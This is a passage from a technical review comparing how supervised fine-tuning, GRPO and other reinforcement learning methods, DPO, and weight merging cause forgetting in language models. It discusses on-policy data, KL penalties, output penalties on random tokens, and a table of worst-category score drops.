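On-policy data seems to explain why GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT. SFT on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of it. GRPO's KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, because removing it left the trade-off between gains and losses about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The way GRPO compares answers within a group doesn't explain it either, because REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without that comparison, also caused little forgetting.

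Chen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simulation of a distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside samples took probability from the old peak to cover the new one, while training on the model's own samples moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact. The advantage disappeared when the model could represent only one peak, so the explanation depends on language models keeping different abilities fairly separate.

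They didn't test DPO or merging. If the finding also holds for preference pairs, iterative DPO with new answers in each round should cause less forgetting than DPO on a fixed dataset, and merging would have less to repair. Lu and colleagues used only off-policy pairs, so their results may overstate the benefit of merging for a developer who can generate new answers.

### Reinforcement learning can still forget

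Models trained on on-policy data can still forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model, on five recent visual reasoning tasks in turn. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% on each task right after learning it but 55.9% at the end of the sequence. Its average on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9. SFT did worse, with 40.3% on the five tasks and 44.9 on the benchmarks. This matches Chen and colleagues' ranking of the two methods, but not the amount of forgetting they found.

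Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty measures the wrong thing. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · KL_old / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length and KL_old is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. A penalty computed on new prompts controls this only if the two sets of prompts are similar. DPO has the same limitation, since its loss covers only the preference pairs.

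This is the best argument for acting on the weights, but the evidence is mixed. Luo and colleagues' own method penalises movement in the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks. It reached 67.3% at the end of the sequence with a penalty on absolute distance, which holds most of those parameters almost still. With a squared penalty, which has the same form as merging at every step, it reached only 57.4%, barely better than GSPO alone.

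In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses after training Qwen3-VL on a single task. In the worst case, the model trained with GRPO reached 99.8% accuracy on medical questions, but its score on another benchmark fell by 67%. The average over all benchmarks often stayed flat because other scores improved, so the researchers report a worst-k curve, which plots the mean change over the k benchmarks whose scores fell most.

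Their remedy penalises differences between the policy's outputs and the original model's on sequences of random tokens. With this penalty, the worst loss was between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations of task and model size. Averaging the weights after training also reduced forgetting, but it preserved less of the gain on the new task and left a larger worst-case loss. So the simpler change here is to keep an output penalty and compute it on different inputs. But Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in text-only models, so the 67% figure is a poor guide to ordinary preference training.

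Lu and colleagues report scores by category, so a similar check is possible for merging. The table gives the largest fall in any of the seven categories, as a percentage of the reference model's score.

| Model | AdamW | AdamW with tuned β | Linear merge after training | OnDARE | OnTIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | −4.7 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −7.1 | −4.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −4.4 | −0.5 | −3.3 | −0.4 | −3.5 |
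| Llama-3-8B | −1.0 | −2.5 | −11.7 | −3.8 | −2.3 |

OnDARE had the best benchmark average of these methods on all three models, but its largest drop on any one benchmark was bigger than AdamW's on two of them. Tuning β limited the largest drop better than OnDARE on two models and about equally well on the third. Most of these drops are small, and picking the worst of seven scores exaggerates noise, so the table isn't enough to rank the methods. But it does show that OnDARE's better averages aren't evidence that it protects the benchmarks more evenly.

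### Comparisons still missing

Some merging schemes have been tested against simpler alternatives more thoroughly than others. One-off averaging has been compared with early stopping and penalties on weight distance. Lin and colleagues found averaging better, while the ANCHOR experiments mostly favoured the alternatives. Moving references have been compared with a range of β values, SimPO and HyPO. Lu and colleagues compared online merging with a tuned β and with LoRA, but not with SimPO, and their work predates HyPO and GAW-PO. Dutulescu and colleagues didn't include a merging method, although their small-β test would suit one well.

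The most informative experiment would train the same SFT model with DPO on off-policy pairs and on newly generated pairs, each with and without merging, and report the worst benchmark score as well as the average. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama-3 experiments, the moving reference helped DPO less with pairs that the starting model wrote than with off-policy pairs, but this is only a hint because the two experiments also began from different models.
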